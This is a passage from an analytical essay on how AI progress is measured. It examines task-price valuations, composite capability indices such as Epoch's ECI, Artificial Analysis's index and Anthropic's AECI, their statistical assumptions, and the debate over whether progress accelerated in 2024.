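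Those who want to add up task values can reply that these thresholds average out over a large economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It studied more than 6,000 text-based tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, and found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps. The average value of many tasks may therefore rise smoothly even if the value of each one jumps.

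Averaging doesn't solve the problem of prices, however. Both GDPval and the RLI value a task at what people charge for it, and that price will fall once AI can do the work. If several AI companies could complete any RLI project for \$50, competition would push the total price of all 240 projects towards \$12,000. An agent that completed them all would still have "earned" \$143,991 on the RLI's scale.

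Mazeika and colleagues partly deal with this by measuring "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle when buyers use the cheapest acceptable method for each project. In this example it is 92%. If the price then fell another tenfold, to \$5 a project, autoflation would rise only to 99%. Plotting the cost on a logarithmic axis would avoid the 100% ceiling, but it would still track the price of the 240 old projects without measuring the value of new ones.

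Old prices can greatly overstate the value of work that computers do. In Nordhaus's comparison, one modern computer did as much arithmetic as 470 billion people working by hand. If each person's work were valued at \$10,000 a year, the computer's annual output would be worth \$4.7 quadrillion, roughly 40 times world output. Arithmetic is no longer valued at that rate because computers have made it almost free.

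Using new prices has the opposite fault. Suppose an economy spends half its wages on writing reports and half on nursing, and AI then learns to write the reports for almost nothing. AI does half the work when measured at the old prices, but almost none at the new prices if people want no more reports than before, because nursing then accounts for nearly all the value. Statisticians face this choice in every price index, but the two results usually stay close because most prices change by only a few percent a year. They differ widely when the cost of a task falls several hundredfold.

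## How composite capability indices are built

Composite indices combine test scores directly, without using prices to weight different kinds of work. Some are weighted averages, for which the publisher chooses the tests and sets their weights. For others, the publisher assumes that each model has a single hidden, or latent, ability and estimates the values that best explain all the scores at once.

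### Weighted averages

The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is a weighted average. If $s_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that test, then

$$I = 100\sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
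| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general questions. These scores average about 26, the model's official total. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the total would be 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, it would be 23.4.

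Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in that field. In its finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its weight in the main index. Weights are easier to defend when they serve a specific purpose like this than when they make science count for exactly as much as coding in a measure of general intelligence.

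The publisher also has to convert unlike results to a common range. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which have no maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 percentage points on that component and 0.75 points on the whole index. The firm freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so that models added later can't change it.

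Another 5% of the index rewards models for not giving false answers on AA-Omniscience. A model that started declining to answer instead of guessing could gain up to 5 points. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, has the same weight, so a model would have to go from failing every task to passing all of them to gain 5 points on that test.

An index's scale changes whenever its tests change. If a model scores 90% on a saturated test with a weight of 10%, and 30% on its replacement, its index falls by 6 points although the model is the same. Minor revisions also affect scores, which rose slightly in August 2026 when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers.

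To continue a series across versions of an index, a statistician needs at least one model with a score on both. Suppose one model scores 60 on the old version and 40 on the new one, and its successor scores 50 on the new one. Adding the 20-point difference gives the successor 70 on the old scale, but multiplying by 60/40 gives it 75. Both methods are reasonable, and the gap between their results can grow with every revision.

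All of this matters a great deal for measuring progress over many years, because old and new models rarely share a useful test. A customer comparing this month's models can mostly ignore it, since those models were all run on the same tests.

### One number that explains many scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a latent-ability index whose method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For that paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent settings, and others came from outside sources whose settings varied. The researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

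They assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is steep when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, so scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% within a narrow range of capability. The curve is approximate. For example, even a very weak model can score about 25% by guessing on a test with four options per question.

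If the difficulty and slope are known, a score $s$ gives the model's capability:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

### A worked example

If models W, X and Y score 27%, 50% and 88% on a test with $D = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, their capabilities are −1, 0 and 2, since $\ln(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$, $\ln(0.50/0.50) = 0$ and $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$.

A second, harder test then appears. X scores 12% on it, Y scores 50%, and a new model, Z, scores 73%. Nobody runs W on the second test or Z on the first.

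| Model | First test | Second test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | – | −1 |
| X | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | – | 73% | 3 |

X and Y took both tests, so we can use their scores to work out the second test's difficulty and slope. Y scores 50% on it, so its difficulty must equal Y's capability, 2. X is 2 units below that and scores 12%, which requires a slope of 1. Z scores 73%, so its capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. That places W and Z 4 units apart, although they took no test in common. The method also predicts unmeasured scores of about 95% for Z on the first test and about 5% for W on the second.

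The link's accuracy depends on the models that provide it. If X had scored 18% on the second test instead of 12%, the slope would be 0.76 and Z's capability would be 3.3, even though Z's own score would be the same.

Real scores are never this consistent. Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), and no set of values fits all 1,324 scores exactly. Their program starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

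The method resembles item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together from their answers. Item response theory uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used only each benchmark's overall score, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. MMLU's about 16,000 questions therefore count as one score, and splitting MMLU into two benchmarks would roughly double its influence on the result. So a latent-ability index also has weights, but they are implicit and depend on which benchmarks are included.

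The tests are also chosen differently than they would be for a weighted average. Epoch AI keeps old, saturated benchmarks such as MMLU and the common-sense test WinoGrande because those are the tests that distinguish early models from one another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index excludes tests with Elo-style ratings because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

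### Zero, unit and error bars

As with Elo ratings, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score. Doubling them all and halving every slope would not change any either. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, as the first test had in the example above.

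On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's public index sets the same two models at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index. This conversion puts GPT-4 at 125.0 and o3 at 146.7, close to their published scores of 126.2 and 147.1. Small differences are expected because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed.

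Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving one model's capability until the fitting error grew by 5%. That shows how firmly the data hold a value in place, but it isn't a confidence interval. Epoch AI later refitted the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of the data and published 90% intervals:

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
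| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is as wide as five or six months of progress at the frontier, so its narrow lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is weak evidence that it is more capable.

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model for its better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Tim H (2026) soon pointed out, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the results depend on how perfect scores are handled. On an S-shaped curve, only an infinitely capable model scores 100%, so statisticians often replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. With a slope of 1, replacing 100% with 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with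 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above.

### Trends and forecasts

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so the method did not force scores to rise steadily over time. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. The index also allows comparisons between periods that used different tests. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

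The single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25, for 71%. It also tracks time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

$$H = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here $H$ is the time horizon in minutes. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for formulas based on single benchmarks. For o3 it gives 108 minutes, and METR measured 110.

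In one of several forecasts, the researchers extended the trend by three years and got a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. It is too early to judge that forecast, but its first part has held up well. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, a rise of 0.55 units a year gives a capability of about 3.34 in November 2026 and a horizon of 38 hours. METR reported a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra that month. Some of this agreement is luck, since an error of 0.1 units would change the predicted horizon by about 45%.

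They also tested the method on past data. A line through the frontier models released before September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before reasoning models arrived. The size of the underestimate depends on which models are used to draw the line. In Epoch AI's later analysis, which leaves out models from before 2023, models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. That trend reaches about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

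Finally, Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the index could reveal an acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress when all models sped up. But the method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The acceleration of April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, fell just short of their threshold of a twofold increase. As they acknowledge, with so many false alarms, such a result is little more than a reason to look for other evidence.

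### Indices built for other purposes

Anthropic made AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even when they look similar. For example, the gap between o1 and o3 is 6.5 points on AECI and 4.4 on the public index.

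AECI is useful for following one company's models, including unreleased ones. METR used it in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. EconoTimes reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the recent acceleration in AECI, though METR had no decisive evidence. Epoch AI publishes the code for its index, so outsiders can rerun it, but they can't rerun Anthropic's private tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

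Kinniment and colleagues modelled another measure, the MCI, for METR's November 2026 update on abilities that could speed up AI research. The MCI supplements METR's time horizons.

The ASOTA index of Douglas and Verstyuk measures the progress of the whole field and gives no score to individual models. They needed a single figure for the output of AI research, to put into an economic equation with computing power and the number of researchers as inputs. They took 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset from the website Papers With Code and recorded every new best result. The index grows each day by a factor of $1 + \Delta$, where

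$$\Delta = (\text{average improvement}) \times \frac{\text{tests with a new record}}{\text{tests added in the past year}}$$

The average gives more weight to tests that more models have taken. Suppose models set new records on two tests on the same day. One record rises from 80% to 84%, a 5% improvement, on a test with 30 entries. The other rises from 50% to 60%, a 20% improvement, on a test with 10 entries. The weighted average improvement is 8.75%. If 500 tests joined in the past year, the index grows by $8.75\% \times 2/500$, or 0.035%.

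Douglas and Verstyuk defined five other indices from the same data. These weight every test equally or treat new tests differently. They chose this one partly because obsolete tests drop out of the calculation. But measuring improvement as a percentage of the old score gives more weight to gains on tests where models do badly. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as 98 times as large as a rise from 98% to 99%, whereas the two are equal on Epoch AI's curve.

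## Whether composite indices answer the objection

Two composites can give very different sizes to the same gain in a score, as Epoch AI's index and Douglas and Verstyuk's do. Anyone who wants to use a composite as the measure of AI progress therefore has to defend one particular way of combining scores. The defence needs four claims:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number loses little.
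2. Equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability.
3. The scale stays the same when the tests change.
4. The index tracks something people care about.

A report that AI progress is accelerating depends on all four claims, but a ranking of this year's models does not depend on claims 2 and 3.

### How much one number leaves out

There is strong evidence that benchmark scores rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain such a pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Every pair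 of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation.

It is less clear what this common factor is. Across a primary school, height, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate strongly because all three increase with age, even if tall ten-year-olds are no better at arithmetic than short ones. Newer AI models are likewise better at almost everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error on this drop includes zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of open models appeared to be a proxy for their size.

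Much of what a composite index captures is the difference between older and newer models. This matters little to someone tracking progress over several years, who wants to measure that difference, but it matters more to a customer choosing between two models released in the same month.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number could describe a model, but acknowledged that it can't do so fully. Their method underestimated Claude models' scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench than predicted. Epoch AI warns that its general index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score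 of 155 can have a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

Zhu measured how much these differences matter by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. On four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor description explained 81%. The three-factor description had no advantage when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though those methods made worse predictions overall. These results suggest that a single number loses only a little information about today's models.

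A single axis may not always summarize AI capabilities well. Gregory Lewis points out that one axis works well for language models partly because they resemble each other, just as one axis works fairly well for people because human brains are similar. If people took the same benchmarks, their scores would fit the models' common factor much less well. A future AI system with a very different design might fit it poorly too.

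### What sets the size of a step

Lewis's main objection, from August 2026, is that the S-shaped curve Epoch AI assumes, rather than the data, determines the distances between models' scores on the index.

Suppose a company releases one model a year and the index scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose also that each point doubles a model's odds of success on a benchmark task. On a benchmark of difficulty 2, the models then score 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. Here are those models on three scales:

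| Model | Benchmark score | Index, $C$ | Doubling scale, $2^C$ | Square-root scale, $\sqrt{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second | 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Third | 67% | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 80% | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |

Progress is steady on the index, accelerates on the doubling scale and slows down on the square-root scale. All three scales put the models in the same order. They also fit the benchmark scores equally well if the curve changes with the scale. On the doubling scale, for example, a model of strength $S = 2^C$ has a predicted score of

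$$\frac{S}{S+T}, \qquad T = 2^D$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$. The third model's predicted score is $8/(8+4)$, or 67%, as before. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent. Running more benchmarks would not show which scale is right, because all three predict the same score for every model on every benchmark.

Epoch AI regards its scale as linear, though it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. The scale has a definite meaning on any one benchmark, since a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it starts. But the factor depends on the benchmark's slope. It is about 1.5 on WinoGrande, whose slope is 1, and about 3.5 on a benchmark whose slope is 3. Epoch AI also makes the stronger claim that equal steps should be equally "impressive", and it's hard to see what evidence could confirm that.

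The choice of curve can matter even if capability minus difficulty determines the score. Statisticians sometimes use a curve that is based on the normal distribution and looks very similar to Epoch AI's. Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 88% and 99% on a benchmark. On Epoch AI's curve, the step from 88% to 99% is 1.3 times as large as the step from 50% to 88%. The two steps are almost equal on the normal curve, so a statistician using it wouldn't report the acceleration that Epoch AI's curve shows.

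Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. Scores on Epoch AI's index correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. Ranks would still be a bad measure of progress, because if a company released its next model as 100 small upgrades instead of all at once, the top rank would rise by 100 instead of 1. A broad resemblance between two charts is enough to tell whether models have improved since 2023, but not whether they improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

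The best reply uses a stricter model that the statistician Georg Rasch developed for human tests. In a Rasch model, every test has the same slope, so one point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test, just as 100 Elo points do against every opponent. The size of a gain would no longer depend on which benchmark measured it.

However, real benchmarks have different slopes, so Epoch AI would have to discard many of them or commission new ones that fit. The points would also measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A model that doubles its odds on mathematics questions isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics, for the same reasons that a chatbot with twice the odds of winning votes isn't necessarily twice as useful. Someone could also still plot the odds instead of their logarithm, which would turn the steady progress in the table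 back into exponential growth.

Alternatively, a statistician can assume only that more capable models get higher scores, without assuming a particular shape for the curve relating capability to score. This approach, called Mokken scaling, can use many kinds of benchmarks, but it gives only an ordinal scale.

### Tests that change with the models

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so an index that covers a longer period needs new ones regularly. Benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish the models available at the time, and often tasks that laboratories are already working on. A change in the tests can therefore look like a change in the models, and one side makes this argument in the dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024.

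Suppose that old tests depend equally on coding and on other work, while new tests depend 90% on coding. Models A, B and C come out a year apart:

| Step | Gain in coding | Gain in other work | Gain on old tests | Gain on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| B to C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Model C has saturated the old tests, so nobody can observe its gain of 1.5 on them. A statistician links the two sets of tests through A and B, and finds that 1.1 units on the new tests correspond to 1.5 on the old ones. Converted to the old scale, the gain from B to C is $1.9 \times 1.5/1.1 \approx 2.6$. Progress seems to have sped up by 73%, although it was constant when measured by the original balance of skills.

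A defender of the index could say that progress in coding did speed up in this example, and that customers who pay for coding would notice. That is a good reason to report faster progress in coding. But the index would show faster progress in general capability, and a reader couldn't tell that the acceleration came from a change in what the tests covered.

New tests may also distinguish models over a narrower or wider range of ability than old ones. Epoch AI's equation has a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. Ho and colleagues add that few models do well on the newest tests yet, so the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

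Schools have a similar problem when they measure how much children learn from year to year. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test. Test designers therefore give neighbouring year groups some questions in common and use these to link the tests in a chain, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. But the early tests are mostly arithmetic and the later ones include algebra, so the skills being measured gradually change along the chain. Lewis notes that different linking methods can make children's progress seem to speed up or stall as they get older, and that little evidence shows which method is right.

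Designers of school tests have much better data than designers of AI indices. They may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of children, whereas Epoch AI's index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models by Lewis's count, with many scores missing. But AI researchers have one advantage. They can give GPT-4 a test written in 2026 if its developer still offers access to it, whereas school testers can no longer test a fourteen-year-old at age eight. Such retesting would strengthen the links between old and new tests, but only where the old model scores far enough above zero for the result to be informative.

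### Constructed numbers that people use anyway

The strongest argument for composites may be that people find many constructed numbers useful without believing that their units are natural. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test. The designers of IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they fit the scores to a bell curve. This method, rather than any discovery about intelligence, makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145. IQ still helps predict school results, job performance and the risk of dying in an accident.

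However, an IQ score mostly compares a person with others who took the test at about the same time. When raw scores rise over the decades, test designers reset the average to 100. An AI index is harder to design because its users want to compare models across many years.

GDP is a closer comparison, since governments use it to measure growth. Statisticians have no natural way to add haircuts to cars, so they use prices. Some of their rules are conventions. If two neighbours stop cleaning their own homes and pay each other to do it, GDP rises although the homes are no cleaner. Economists accept this partly because GDP usually moves with employment and tax revenue, which they can measure separately. GDP's weights also have a meaning outside statistics because they reflect what buyers pay, while the implicit weights in Epoch AI's index have no such meaning.

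These examples show that an index doesn't need a natural unit to be useful, but it does need evidence from outside the index. Epoch AI's index predicts time horizons well, but time horizons also come from tests. The horizons inferred from the index differ greatly from those on work inside OpenAI and Google, and Naam attributes part of this gap to the way people build benchmarks. Benchmark builders need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

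Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not solve this problem. Kearns argues for combining many flawed benchmarks because their separate errors should tend to cancel. If each of 40 benchmarks has an independent random error of 10 points, the error of their average is only about 1.6 points. But if all 40 also overstate models' performance at real work by 5 points, the average is still 5 points too high.

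### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Anthropic has used a composite to look for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It takes the best configuration of each model on its internal index, AECI, and leaves out models that didn't advance its frontier. It fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the two groups.

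The highest ratio comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope after the break would have been about a third lower.

Anthropic also fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size.

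The index can't show what caused the bend. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who attributed the gains to human work done without much help from AI. Anthropic also estimated that its overall progress would double only if AI sped up its staff roughly ten times as much as they reported, partly because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. It concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described that model's AI research abilities as on the expected trend.

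Some of these conclusions would still hold on any scale that kept the models in the same order:

| Conclusion | Holds on every such scale? |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 can't both lie on one rising trend line | Yes |
| Mythos Preview is 5.8 points, or five months, ahead of the trend | No |
| Progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast | No |

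The more capable model came out first, so the two models can't both lie on one rising line. This is evidence that the models differ, perhaps in size, but not that progress accelerated. The measured acceleration depends on how the scale is spaced. If AECI exaggerates every gain above Opus 4.6 by a factor of two, the ratio of 4.3 should be about 2.1. If the top of the scale is compressed enough, the acceleration disappears.

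The claim that GPT-4 led for about a year also survives, since it depends only on which model was best at each date. The five-month lead over the trend doesn't survive, even though it is also a length of time, because Anthropic had to extend a straight line beyond the models it had already measured.

Even the ranking of models depends on which tests are used. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely.

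Despite these faults, Anthropic can still treat a bend as a reason to investigate, even without knowing the right size of a point. But if a rule required Anthropic to stop when the ratio reached 2, the decision would depend on the scale's spacing and on where Anthropic put the break.

### What composites repair

Composites largely solve the problem of saturation, provided that people keep writing harder tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates why new tests matter with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest problems. In that model, a score of 50% implies an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95%, close to the ceiling, gives a less precise estimate of 176, give or take 4.

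Composites also handle missing results well. A reader of Epoch AI's announcement preferred the index to time horizons as a measure of general capability because the index draws on more data and more varied tests. The reader acknowledged, however, that the index's points are hard to interpret.

Composite indices are better at ranking models than at measuring the speed of progress. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores and the effect of removing benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. Removing them hardly changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new one. But it shifted the index's growth rate by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 each year that compounds to more than 11 over five years.

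## Where the measures disagree and whether a better one is possible

If a few suspect benchmarks can change how fast an index rises, two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress has sped up. People have argued most about 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In Epoch AI's data, the best index score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 132 fourteen months later. It then reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain almost three times as large in about the same amount of time.

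In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a single straight line could describe records like this one. It used four measures: its main index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. To each measure it fitted a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepened over time. The most extreme curve was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

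A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For the main index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added the next model and repeated the process. It mainly compared the errors of predictions up to six months ahead. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. These lines showed a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Several steepening curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

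The separate lines had the advantage of hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming. But they help to explain why Epoch AI dates the bend in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. If scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 4 points in October, and then rise by 16 points a year, the second line extended backwards meets the first in April. A bend dated to April is therefore compatible with a jump in the autumn.

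Gregory Lewis suspects that the tests changed more than the pace of progress did. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis found that these benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones do. Their slopes in Epoch AI's equation were about 1.5 times as steep on average, and about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. He would expect this if the new tests had tilted the index towards the fastest-improving skills.

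METR tests models on a common set of tasks, so newly added tests can't have tilted its curve in the same way. Lewis instead points to a difference within the set between the shortest tasks, which are single steps, and most longer ones, which require many steps in a row. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on each step gains 5 points on single steps but 24 points on tasks of 20 steps. Steady improvement could therefore make the curve steeper once models have mastered the single steps. This difference would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls by about 25%, rather than rising, if one edits METR's data so that the model succeeds at all the short tasks it failed.

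Lewis's account also loosely fits the other two measures. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, shows no bend. The mathematics index, which contains one older test with a lower slope, appears to bend less than the main index. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

The timing of the bend in METR's curve doesn't fit his explanation well. Single-step tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, 19 months before the bend. A late effect is possible, because the short tasks still influence the fitted curve after models have mastered them and models improved slowly for part of that time, but the delay still seems long.

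Comparisons on a fixed test are better evidence against him. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose steeply during reinforcement learning. A change in the mix of tests can't explain either gain. So there was a large new source of improvement at about the right time, at least for science and mathematics. It is much less certain that capability in general sped up, because the three measures that showed a speedup mostly concern programming and mathematics.

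Researchers could settle much of this with new data. They could write harder tests of skills commonly tested before 2024, such as common sense and general knowledge, give them to models from before and after the supposed bend, and refit the index with the balance of skills held constant. If Lewis is right, the bend should mostly disappear. For METR's curve, they could drop the single-step tasks and add enough short multi-step tasks to measure models from GPT-4's time. Both checks are possible only if the old models are still available.

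### What agreement between measures is worth

Three of Epoch AI's four measures agree, but how much this adds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that someone initially gives a real acceleration a probability of 50%. A real acceleration would bend every measure, while a fault in the tests would bend any one measure with a probability of 30%. Seeing one measure bend raises the probability of a real acceleration to

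$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 77\%$$

If the measures have independent faults, a bend in all three raises the probability to 97%, because $0.3^3$ is 0.027. But if one shared fault bends all three, the second and third measures add no evidence and the probability stays at 77%.

Epoch AI's measures lie between these two cases. They cover many of the same models, and the mathematics index uses the same type of equation as the main index. METR fits an S-shaped curve too. WeirdML's disagreement doesn't settle much either, since both sides can explain it. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, while on Lewis's account the trend in scores on a single unchanging benchmark shouldn't bend.

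Revenue is a measure independent of the benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But Todd adds that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. If one company earns \$10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns \$1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. A change in the mix of companies can therefore alter the revenue trend, just as a change in the mix of tests can alter the trend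 in an index.

METR had more varied evidence when it assessed Anthropic in late 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the result as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment's composite index, AECI, uses Epoch AI's method and much of its data, so it is not an independent check on Epoch AI's index. METR also saw internal company evidence that no benchmark contains, but outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

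### Lessons from thermometers

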